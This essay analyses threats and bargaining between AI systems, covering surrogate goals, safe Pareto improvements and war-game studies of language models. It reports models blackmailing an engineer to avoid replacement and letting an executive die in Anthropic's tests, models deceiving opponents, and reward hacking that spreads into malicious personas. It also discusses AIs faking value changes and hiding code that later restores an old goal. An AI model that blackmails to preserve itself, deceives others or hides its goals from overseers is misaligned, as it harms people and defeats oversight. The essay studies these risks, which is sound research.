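Suppose there are four AIs, and any AI that doesn't care about people might threaten any that does. If *k* of them care, there are *k*(4 − *k*) pairs of threatener and target. If humanity could also be a target, there are (*k* + 1)(4 − *k*) pairs.

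| AIs that care about people | Pairs among the AIs | Pairs if humanity is also a target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Aligning one AI raises the count, while aligning all four brings it to zero, so the argument is strongest if alignment succeeds for some AIs and fails for others. The count is crude because it ignores how strong each party is and how likely it is to follow through. It also assumes that every caring AI cares about everyone. Four AIs that each cared only about their own country's citizens could still threaten one another.

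An aligned AI could also defend people. It might disable a rival's weapons, detect an engineered disease early or move people out of danger, leaving them safer than they would be without it. It could do much less to protect digital minds running on a rival's computers.

An aligned AI, A, can also use threats to deter a rival, B, from harming people. If B wants paperclips, A can threaten to destroy B's paperclip factories in response to any harm to people, and caring about people doesn't make this threat less believable. But B might build the factories under a city. A would then hurt the people it wanted to protect if it retaliated, while B would have no such worry about attacking A. Deterrence is also weak against a rival that is already losing and has little left to protect.

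The remaining defence is to refuse, which is easiest for a target that doesn't much mind the harm. If A regards the threatened suffering as equivalent to losing a million chips, and B demands 100, A's critical risk is only 0.01%. Unless A has adopted a policy of refusal, it should hand over the chips even if it is almost sure that B is bluffing. The more deeply an AI cares, the smaller its critical risk. A caring AI might give in to nearly every threat, in which case few people would suffer from threats being carried out, but much of what the AI controlled would go to agents that put it to no good use.

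### Could the AI hide or change what it values?

An AI might avoid extortion by concealing what it cares about. Baumann mentions misrepresenting one's values as an interesting strategy against threats but does not explore it.

An aligned AI would have particular trouble pretending not to care about people. Miller and colleagues note that agents reveal their values through their actions, and that an AI could mislead observers only by sometimes acting against its own interests. Each time an aligned AI protects people, it shows that it cares about them. To convince a rival that it doesn't, it might have to leave some of them in distress. Hiding its values would be even harder for an AI spread over many star systems, because it would have to store its code in many places and coordinate the deception between them.

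The AI could instead change its values. Miller and colleagues identify three conditions under which an AI would probably want to. It must expect the change to serve its current goals, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. An aligned AI with powerful rivals could meet all three conditions.

The most direct way for an aligned AI to make itself less of a target would be to stop caring about suffering. Rivals would then gain nothing by threatening to cause it. But the AI would also stop preventing suffering from every other source, so the change would usually be a bad one by the AI's original values.

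A milder change would limit how much harm the AI takes into account. Baumann credits Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, with the idea of reducing the size of threats by cutting off an agent's utility function, its numerical measure of how good outcomes are, at a certain level. If A treats a billion suffering minds as no worse than a million, B gains no extra leverage by threatening more than a million. But if a war or an accident created the first million, A would have no reason to prevent the rest.

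An AI can also attach a large penalty to giving in, which amounts to the policy of refusal discussed above. The strangest option Miller and colleagues describe is for the AI to benefit from its enemies' hostility. A paperclip maximiser that expected enemies could visibly acquire an intense dislike of green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of more paperclips of any colour. Surrogate goals are a similar way to draw threats away from people.

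All these changes work only if rivals believe they are real. If B thinks A is pretending, B will keep threatening whatever A cared about before. B has good reason to be suspicious, because faking the change would serve A's old values even better than making it. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that really changes its goal but hides a virus near its code that will later restore the old one. Even an honest AI would have to use resources searching itself for such a virus, and potential allies would trust it less because they could not rule one out.

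A series of sensible changes to an AI's goals can also end in a terrible outcome. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal.

Suppose war would leave the allies with 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, while surrender would lead to 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. If they value each item at half a point, war is worth 50 points to them and surrender 150, so they surrender. The first AI originally wanted paperclips and now works to eliminate them, although it approved every change to its goals. An AI that started out caring about people could end up working against them in the same way.

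Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could guard against this by accepting only changes that are also improvements by the standard of its earlier goals. But the alliance depended on each member trusting the other's new goal. If the paperclip maximiser uses its old goal to rule out later changes, or makes the new goal easy to undo, the thumbtack maximiser has less reason to rely on it. Human overseers would also find it hard to tell whether an AI was rewriting its values to protect those values or to abandon them.

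### Threats in a world that trades

The same problem arises among people with different moral views. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether a good future is possible if only a minority of people come to hold the correct moral view.

Trade offers some hope for people whose values conflict. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a minority wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Advanced AI might help by finding such bargains and enforcing the contracts.

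Threats could spoil this. In the essay's example, someone who is indifferent to animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who cares about them hands over resources. Whether or not the person who cares gives in, they will probably think the world is worse than if the one making the threat had never existed. The argument that caring about human values makes an aligned AI a target uses the same reasoning, though this example doesn't depend on whether an AI is aligned.

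The essay explains why even a small number of executed threats could be disastrous. Suppose a share *s* of all resources goes into carrying out threats, the rest goes into good things, and each unit spent on threats does *w* times as much harm as a unit of the rest does good. The value of the future, as a fraction of what it could have been, is then

(1 − *s*) − *sw*.

If *s* is 1% and *w* is 10, the future keeps 89% of its possible value. If *w* is 100, the harm slightly outweighs all the good, even though 99% of resources go to good things. The multiplier *w* could be large because suffering matters more than happiness, as some moral views hold, or because great suffering takes fewer resources to produce than great happiness.

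On other views, the outcome depends on how we combine goods and bads. Some people think goods matter less and less as they accumulate, so their total value can never exceed some limit. If bads count separately and have no limit, a vast future would soon approach the limit for goods while the bads kept growing. If bads have an equal limit, a vast future could approach both limits and end up worth about nothing. But if we subtract bads from goods before applying the limit, and bads don't weigh much more heavily, a few executed threats would still leave a mostly great future.

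Even if nobody carried out a threat, a caring minority could lose most of its resources to people with fewer scruples, because people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think it is obvious that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last. Groups that expected to gain from extortion would have reason to resist such a system.

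In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that we should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even if this requires large sacrifices. They acknowledge that they have not looked into the matter closely, and they do not estimate how often threats would occur. The essay mainly shows how much could be at stake even if few threats are carried out.

### An AI that is almost aligned

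People who worry that alignment could increase suffering are sometimes thinking of a different danger, called a near miss, in which an AI's goals are close to human values but contain a flaw that makes the result terrible. In a reply to a comment on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, a researcher there mentioned near misses as a possible downside of some alignment work.

Sotala and Gloor give a historical example of how learning human values could go wrong. Some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they feared it would cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to values like these might permit enormous suffering for reasons that nobody would accept on reflection.

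A more extreme case is a sign error. Suppose developers design an AI to maximize an accurate measure of what people value. A small mistake by the developers could reverse the sign, making the AI minimize that measure instead. It would then cause suffering deliberately. An AI with a random goal would be much less likely to seek out the futures we most want to avoid.

A near miss involves no threat or refused demand, so it could happen with only one AI in the world. The remedies also differ, since careful testing and the ability to correct an AI after it has started running might help with a reversed goal, but better bargaining would not. A perfectly aligned AI can still be a target, though it cannot be a near miss. A slightly misaligned AI might be both, because getting a few human values wrong would not stop it from minding most kinds of suffering.

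Yudkowsky suggested designing AIs so that they never contain a complete description of human values. Such an AI could not identify the futures people consider worse than death, so reversing its goal would not make it pursue them. Sotala and Gloor add that this design would also reduce the risk of suffering from attempts to extort the AI. However, the AI could not by itself work towards everything people want, and a rival could still threaten its overseers, who would care about suffering.

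### Three worlds compared

We can compare the danger from threats in different worlds by multiplying four quantities:

expected harm = chance of a threat × chance of refusal × chance of execution × harm.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and the units of harm are arbitrary. The rows differ only in the chance of a threat. In the world with misaligned AIs, this is the chance of a threat against surviving humans, who care about human values but have little to give an extorter. In the world with one dominant AI, it allows for a rival appearing unexpectedly.

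| World | Chance of a threat | Chance of refusal | Chance of execution after refusal | Harm if executed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI with rivals | 40% | 50% | 20% | 1,000 | 40 |
| Misaligned AI with rivals | 5% | 50% | 20% | 1,000 | 5 |
| One dominant aligned AI | 1% | 50% | 20% | 1,000 | 1 |

On these numbers, aligning one AI while its rivals remain makes the expected harm from threats eight times as large. The aligned AI could reduce that harm. If it protected people so well that an executed threat did 125 units of harm instead of 1,000, expected harm would fall to 5, the same as in the misaligned world. If it always refused to give in to threats, expected harm would fall below 40 only if this policy brought the chance of a threat below 20%.

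Alignment might also help the AI become dominant, perhaps because people would be more willing to trust it with power. But if we count only harm from threats, an aligned AI would need about a 90% chance of becoming dominant for its world to do as well as the misaligned one. So these objections don't refute the claim that alignment creates a vulnerability, at least where strong rivals remain and can cause suffering the AI cannot prevent.

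Alignment could still reduce suffering on balance, because threats are only one source of it. A misaligned AI might also cause suffering by accident, for instance by running sentient minds as workers. Suppose such accidental suffering averages 100 units when the AI is misaligned and 10 when it is aligned. If the AI has rivals, threats add 5 units when it is misaligned and 40 when it is aligned, for totals of 105 and 50. Alignment would increase total suffering only if it prevented fewer than 35 units of accidental suffering.

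Near misses could reverse the result again. If a failed attempt at alignment could cause 10,000 units of suffering, a probability of that outcome above about 0.55% would make the aligned world the worse one. Nobody knows the true figures, so this arithmetic cannot establish that alignment reduces suffering overall. But proving that alignment increases suffering would require estimating much more than the danger from threats.

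Researchers who take these dangers seriously have not concluded that we should leave AI misaligned. Sotala and Gloor recommend general alignment work to reduce s-risks, since most people's values oppose vast suffering and an aligned AI would try to prevent it. They also favour work aimed specifically at preventing the worst failures. DiGiovanni writes that solving alignment appears neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. Even if that is right, alignment could still be very useful for preventing them.

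The comparison also considers only suffering. If misaligned AIs would kill everyone, a person who wants humanity to survive has a strong reason to prefer the aligned AI with rivals, even if it attracts more threats. Someone who gives overriding weight to preventing extreme suffering might rank the two differently, but would have to rely on estimates little better than guesses.

A single dominant aligned AI does best in the table, but aiming for one is risky. A race to dominance could provoke the preventive attacks described earlier. Moorhouse and MacAskill also count concentrated power among the obstacles to a good future, because a small group in control is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. If the dominant AI were slightly wrong about human values, no rival would be strong enough to stop it.

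## What present AI systems do when they bargain, threaten or fight

The case so far rests on theory and the history of states, because nobody has observed a conflict between AI systems that could change the course of civilisation. But researchers can put present systems into simulated disputes and record what they do. Nearly all of these experiments use large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of human writing and reply to the text they receive. A developer can turn such a model into an agent by letting its replies trigger actions, such as sending an email or, in a simulation, launching a missile.

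### War games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each lead an invented nation for 14 turns. On each turn, a copy could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from negotiating trade to launching a full nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three scenarios (one starting with an invasion, one with a cyberattack and one with no initial incident) and ran each combination ten times.

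Each action had a severity score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 turns in any scenario. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Military strength also rose steadily for every model, although disarming would have improved a nation's political stability and its influence abroad.

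Four of the five models rarely or never launched nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none, and strikes made up 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The figure was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. Some of its choices may have been little more than noise, because it follows instructions poorly, but the gap suggests that a model's readiness to escalate depends heavily on how its developer trained it. All five models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept.

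*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more demanding game. In this study, called Project Kahn, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do, truthfully or not, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

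In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level move, which could be as mild as putting forces on alert. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly.

The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only one of those was a deliberate choice, by Gemini. The other two cases came from a rule that simulates accidents by occasionally replacing a player's move with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 had instead chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

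The rules of the game explain some of this aggression. On each turn, the side that takes the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins outright, so a model that makes a concession tends to lose ground. One side's gain is the other's loss, so no settlement can leave both with more territory, though it can spare both sides' forces. The game is therefore some evidence of how models compete, but little evidence of whether they would find one of the deals that should be available according to Fearon's theory.

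The prompts also encouraged escalation. Some scenarios included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and the models then reasoned about acting before it passed. This resembles the logic of preventive war, but the prompts had supplied that logic. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and Gemini, playing that leader, called its reputation for unpredictability a strategic asset. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is good evidence that the prompts didn't create the differences between the models, but it doesn't show how much they raised escalation in all three.

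Comparing one model with itself under different conditions is more informative. Payne's escalation scale puts nuclear signalling at 125, tactical use at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest move was typically around 175, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, its highest move was typically around 900, and it won six of eight. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have badly underestimated how far it might escalate.

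The models also deceived one another. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At middle levels, 70% of the time it did something more severe than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust. A reputation for credibility did not reliably prevent conflict. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and the game was over by turn 7. GPT-5.2 also trusted its copy, but that game ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These single games illustrate the earlier point that credible commitments can encourage conflict as well as prevent it, but they are weak evidence for it.

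A much larger study found calmer behavior. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear force in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening it in 8% to 22%.

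Part of the contrast arises because Payne's study counts whole games, while the other counts answers to a single multiple-choice question. An average game of Payne's required about 31 decisions from the two players together. If each decision had independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would have included at least one use, which is half the rate Payne observed. The rest of the gap probably comes from rules that reward escalation and from opponents who respond to each other's moves, both of which are absent from a single question.

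Jensen and colleagues also found that models often answered the same prompt differently. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea but only 10% when advising the United States. Some of this variation may reflect the countries' real doctrines, and without human answers to compare, we can't say whether the models are more warlike than officials would be. But because answers to the same question vary this much, 21 games are too few to establish a model's strategic character.

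### Blackmail in the office

In the war games, the instructions put the models into a conflict, whereas Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model doing ordinary office work would turn to extortion. It gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. According to Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. This is extortion in the strict sense, because the model had no reason to expose the affair except to get its way.

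Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) extended the test to 16 leading models from several developers. Each model worked for a fictional company, had a harmless business goal and could send emails without approval. VentureBeat reported that leading models resorted to blackmail 65% to 96% of the time when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. In a more extreme version, the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. Fortune (2025) reported that most models did so, though Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived".

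The blackmail scenario was contrived too. Anthropic deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and it says that they generally preferred ethical options when they had any. The scenario also met several of the conditions that Baumann lists as favouring extortion, including a target with something to give and a way to reach that target. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often a deployed model would blackmail somebody. But the experiment showed that models could recognise an opportunity for extortion and take it without being told to.

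It measured only whether a model would make the threat, not what the model would do after a refusal. The response to a refusal matters more for suffering risks, since most of the harm from extortion comes from threats that fail.

The behaviour turned out to be easy to change. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone on this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. In a more technical account, Anthropic says that one small set of training conversations, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, was enough to bring the rate to zero. These conversations had little in common with the test, so the model seems to have learned something broader than avoiding blackmail in that scenario.

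Training on examples close to the test appears to achieve less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on such artificial scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A model can therefore score well on a well-known test and still misbehave in other situations. Later models might also recognise the scenario as a test because it is so famous. Anthropic's figures for these improvements cover only its own models, so they show that a developer can train this behaviour away but don't show whether other developers have done so.

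When Anthropic published the 2025 experiments, it knew of no real-world case of this kind. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on an agent that had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer.

### Threats between AI agents

The blackmail tests targeted a person, whereas *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI agents pressure each other. In one test, two agents negotiate a meeting time on behalf of their users. The first agent scores 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no meeting. The researchers told this agent to get its way by persuasion, deception or coercion, and for coercion they gave it tools that could harm the other agent.

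When the first agent had instructions to negotiate fairly, it got its preferred slot in only 2.7% of runs. The other instructions changed that considerably:

| Instruction to the first agent | Runs in which it got its preferred slot | Runs that ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Coercion gained the first agent very little on average. Its average score, calculated from these shares, was about 0.54, compared with the 0.5 it would have got by settling for an acceptable slot every time. Its user also got no meeting in almost half of the runs. The coercion runs were limited to 8 turns instead of 12, and the share of failures might have been somewhat lower with the longer limit.

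The failures occurred mostly when the second agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise instead of giving in. The first agent held out for its preferred slot and both users lost, a clear case of bargaining breakdown. The stakes were trivial and the aggressive agent was following orders, but this is closer to the theory than anything in the war games, where the rules left little room for a deal that was better for both sides.

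Deception did better because the target didn't know there was anything to resist. In the study's other settings, which mostly concern winning over an overseer, threats also had smaller and less consistent effects than lies.

Models varied widely in their willingness to threaten. Across all the settings, Claude Opus 4.6 expressed a threat in only 17 of the 2,221 runs in which it was instructed to coerce, while some other developers' models threatened in nearly every run. Because every model was instructed to coerce, the study shows what agents can do and will refuse to do but, unlike the blackmail experiments, not what they would try unprompted.

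Other researchers are studying bargaining with hidden information, one of the main obstacles to a deal in Fearon's theory. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 2,160 negotiations in which nine models acted as buyers and suppliers, with the buyer facing either high or low demand. Each model received a prompt written for its role, so the way two models divided the gains shows how they behave under that prompt rather than a natural inclination to drive a hard bargain. The same caution applies to all such work.

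### Malice that spreads from narrow training

The earlier discussion of spite and other conflict-prone preferences left open whether training would ever produce an AI that wanted others to suffer. The most relevant evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it malicious in general. For example, a model trained on code with hidden security flaws that aren't disclosed to the user may start giving hostile answers to questions that have nothing to do with code, as if it were playing a villain.

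The Center on Long-Term Risk helped write the original paper on this effect. It has since worked on two extensions, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. One shows that training on examples of reward hacking can produce the effect. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating, for instance by writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job, and developers may reward it by accident. The other extension shows that the training examples don't need to contain any misbehaviour.

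The Center calls the result a malicious persona, a character that the model adopts across many situations. It considers such personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure for s-risks. Unlike an AI that wants only paperclips, a malicious character might seek to cause suffering even without a rival or a failed negotiation.

Emergent misalignment makes it somewhat more plausible that an AI could develop a taste for cruelty, which was hard to explain by competition for chips or territory alone. A language model has already learned from human writing what cruel characters are like, so training only has to make such a character more prominent, and a developer can do that unintentionally.

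Hostile answers are still a long way from suffering on a cosmic scale. A model that says people should suffer may have no lasting plan to make them suffer, and a developer who notices the change can withdraw the model. The danger would be greater if the persona appeared only in situations the developer hadn't tested, or if a capable model learned to hide it.

### Inoculation prompting

One countermeasure, inoculation prompting, changes what the model learns from bad examples. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "write code with security flaws". Because the instruction accounts for the flaws, training is less likely to turn the model into the sort of character that would sabotage its user. After training, the developer removes the instruction, and the model should go back to writing sound code.

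The Center led work on this technique and reports that it can prevent emergent misalignment. In concurrent and later work, Anthropic found the technique effective against reward hacking and the misalignment that reward hacking causes. The similar results from two organisations are encouraging.

However, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* lists its own paper, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Conditionalization means that a model ties what it has learned to the prompts it saw in training. If this happens, a model might behave well after training only because the instruction is gone and the prompt is unfamiliar. The malicious persona would remain, and a prompt resembling the old one could bring it back. It would be hard to tell whether the persona was really gone using tests that only compare behaviour with and without the instruction.

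The technique also requires the developer to know what to ask for, which is straightforward for insecure code but harder for an unnoticed flaw in the training data.

### Does competition teach spite?

In constant-sum games, the players' scores always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what the other loses. These games are a natural way to train AIs for competition, but they are worrying because they reward two different goals equally. If two players share 10 points, an AI that wants as many points as possible will make the same moves as one that wants its opponent to have as few as possible, so training might produce either.

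The difference would appear only in another kind of game. If each AI could choose either 5 points for both players or 4 for itself and 1 for its opponent, the first would take the 5 and the second would take the 4. An AI of the second kind would also act spitefully in negotiations where both sides could have gained.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether training on constant-sum games generalises to spite, and how the goals a model forms early in training affect the result. It described this research as unpublished in its 2025 review, and the publications listed in its summer 2026 update do not include it. The argument that competition could teach spite has a clear mechanism, but the Center has not yet published a result showing how strong the effect is. Malicious personas have better experimental support, though they arise from different training.

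### Role-play and real commitments

A sceptic can argue that a model playing a Cold War leader just writes what such a leader would say in a thriller. Rivera and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the models may have learned from international relations scholarship, which in the researchers' view covers how states escalate more than how they back down. They haven't tested this idea, but if it is right, the war games reflect the models' training data more than their goals.

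This objection weakens predictions more than the case for concern. An army or a company would also deploy a model by giving it a role and a goal, and if the model controls real weapons or a real email account, a threat it makes in character can do as much damage as a sincere one. But a different role could produce very different conduct, as suggested by the difference between North Korea and the United States in the answers Jensen and colleagues received. A model might also act differently because it suspects a test. Smith and colleagues point out that this could bias the results either way, since the model might behave better than usual, or worse because nothing is at stake.

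The larger gap is between what a model says and the commitments a strategic agent can make. The announcements in Payne's game were not binding, and the models' actions matched them only about 70% of the time. A model that answers the same question differently on different runs cannot make an unbreakable commitment.

That isn't altogether reassuring, because in the earlier toy calculation, threats did the most harm when the threatener had about a 50% chance of following through. An erratic agent with real power could come close to those odds without any strategy.

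None of these experiments lets an AI read its rival's code, bind its successor or make a promise it can't later break. So they can't show whether more capable systems would use such tools to keep the peace or to lock themselves into incompatible demands. Some newer work comes closer to testing this, including *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) and the Center's first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements.

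## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Refusing to give in to threats works by making them rarer. Another approach is to assume that some threats will fail and be carried out, and to try to make sure that nobody suffers when they are.

### Giving threats a harmless target

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* explains the idea through a business dispute. Bob has delegated some decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice follows through, she is $100 poorer and Bob loses customers.

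Bob therefore gives his agent a surrogate goal. He tells it to mind Alice burning $100 exactly as much as it minds her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent gives in to this threat as often as it would have to the old one, so she loses nothing by switching. But if the agent refuses and Alice follows through, she burns $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

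Suppose the adverts would cost Bob $2,000 in lost sales, the agent refuses 40% of threats, and Alice carries out half of the threats it refuses. Alice then runs the adverts after one threat in five, which costs Bob an average of $400 per threat and Alice $20. If she threatens to burn money instead, she still loses an average of $20, but Bob no longer loses the $400. He still loses whatever the agent concedes in the other 60% of cases, and he would need other remedies to stop the extortion itself, because a surrogate goal doesn't.

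In the original proposal, Baumann imagined someone who faces death threats and comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. The goal is deliberately absurd. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so caring about them would not distract the person from the rest of life. People can't easily change their values like this, although Baumann suggests that some people's fury at flag burning might be a surrogate for caring about their country's success. Designers could build such a goal into an AI from the start.

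### Making the surrogate the better target

The agent has to concede to both kinds of threat equally often. If it minded burnt money less than adverts, Alice would get more by threatening adverts and would keep doing so, but if it minded burnt money much more, she could extract more from Bob than before.

If Bob's agent responds to both threats identically, Alice has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat and might threaten the adverts anyway. To give her a reason, DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, has the agent treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener slightly more. Bob's agent might respond to the burning of $100 as it would to $101 of adverts. The agent could instead become slightly less willing to give in to threats of adverts, but then it would also refuse more threats from threateners who had never heard of surrogate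 goals, and Bob would suffer more real attacks.

As with other changes to an AI's values, Alice has to believe that this one is real. Bob is no worse off if she doesn't, but Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains why convincing her may be difficult. Bob's agent protects his sales every day, so it obviously cares about them. It never acts on its concern about burning money, because doing so would waste Bob's resources, so Alice sees no sign that it cares. The best solution is probably an AI whose goals others can inspect directly. Bob should also announce the change before he makes it, since an agent that already has the surrogate goal gains by keeping quiet about it.

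Finally, the change should leave the threatener no worse off, but it should not make threats more profitable either. If threateners were worse off, they might punish the change by attacking the original goal, as they might punish a policy of refusal. Threats to burn $100 and to spend $100 on adverts are easy to match because they cost Alice the same amount to carry out. Threats of death and of making a platinum sphere are much harder to match, because the law punishes only the death threats and a new mining technique could make platinum cheap.

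Baumann discusses several further complications. The surrogate goal must not overlap with the original goal. Someone who adopted "prevent murder" as a surrogate for staying alive would gain nothing, because a death threat would target both. It also helps if the harm to the surrogate goal has no upper limit, since a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Families are another complication. If Bob's relatives also want him to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal, a death threat would still frighten all of them, whereas a threat against one surrogate goal would frighten only one person. A threatener might therefore prefer the death threat.

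A surrogate goal might also not last. An agent that minds money being burnt has reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete it so that nobody can threaten it. Yudkowsky concluded from this instability that the idea fails. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, though he doesn't know how best to build that in. An agent that follows an updateless decision theory would not have to change its values. It would respond to surrogate threats as if they mattered because that policy serves its existing values.

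### When the threatener's costs are hidden

Bob may not know which threat Alice would rather carry out. For example, a friend might run the adverts for her at half price, or she might strongly dislike burning banknotes. Bob can allow for this by making the surrogate threat more attractive to her, but if she is more willing to carry it out than the original threat, she is in a stronger position to demand concessions.

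Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this trade-off. Let θ<sub>O</sub> be Alice's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal, and θ<sub>S</sub> her payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Only Alice knows these numbers, and she threatens the surrogate if θ<sub>S</sub> is larger. In his example, both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and μ is the average amount by which θ<sub>S</sub> exceeds θ<sub>O</sub>. The surrogate then attracts the threat with probability Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two sides settle by the Nash bargaining solution and Alice's threat is fully credible, Bob concedes an extra half of the difference whenever θ<sub>S</sub> is larger. The formulas give these values:

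| Average advantage of the surrogate threat (μ) | Threats that target the surrogate | Average extra concession |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

Whether the extra concession is worth making depends mainly on how much harm the original threat would do. Suppose Alice would carry out 20% of her threats. If each executed threat did 100 units of harm to Bob, raising μ from 0 to 2 would spare him about 8.4 units on average, in return for 0.75 units of extra concessions. If each did only 5 units of harm, raising μ would spare him about 0.4 units, so he would do better to leave it at 0.

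Baumann adds that for some targets no version of the surrogate may be worth adopting. That can't happen with the bell curves in his example, because a surrogate that Alice finds very unattractive deflects few threats but has an even smaller downside, which always leaves a small benefit. His broader point still holds, since with hidden costs Bob can't reliably deflect threats with almost no downside.

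### From threats to wars

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. SPIs generally make conflict less harmful while the agents bargain as if it were as harmful as before.

The earlier example of two AIs that each locked in a demand for 60% of a contested resource shows why the recipe needs its second half. A could avoid war by promising to back down if it found that B had made the same demand, but B could then demand 60% without risk. Lowering a demand exposes that side to exploitation, and raising it makes war more likely, so an SPI of this kind leaves both sides' demands unchanged and affects only what happens when they clash. The two sides also don't have to agree on what is fair.

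The following table shows the payoffs in that example, with A's payoff first. The resource is worth 100, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 40.

| | B demands 60 | B is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| A is flexible | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Suppose the owners of A and B have delegated the dispute to these AIs and have no idea which of the four outcomes to expect. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) develops a framework for comparing games in such situations without predicting how anyone will play them. It builds on Oesterheld and Conitzer's earlier work on SPIs.

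If each delegate could also disarm and promise to settle any clash by a simulated war, neither would do so on its own. An armed rival could take nearly everything from a disarmed delegate, and a delegate facing a disarmed rival would also do better by staying armed. But the owners can jointly instruct both delegates to disarm and to bargain as if a simulated war were worth only 10 to each side. It is actually worth 50 to each, because the winner takes an undamaged resource and each side has an even chance of winning.

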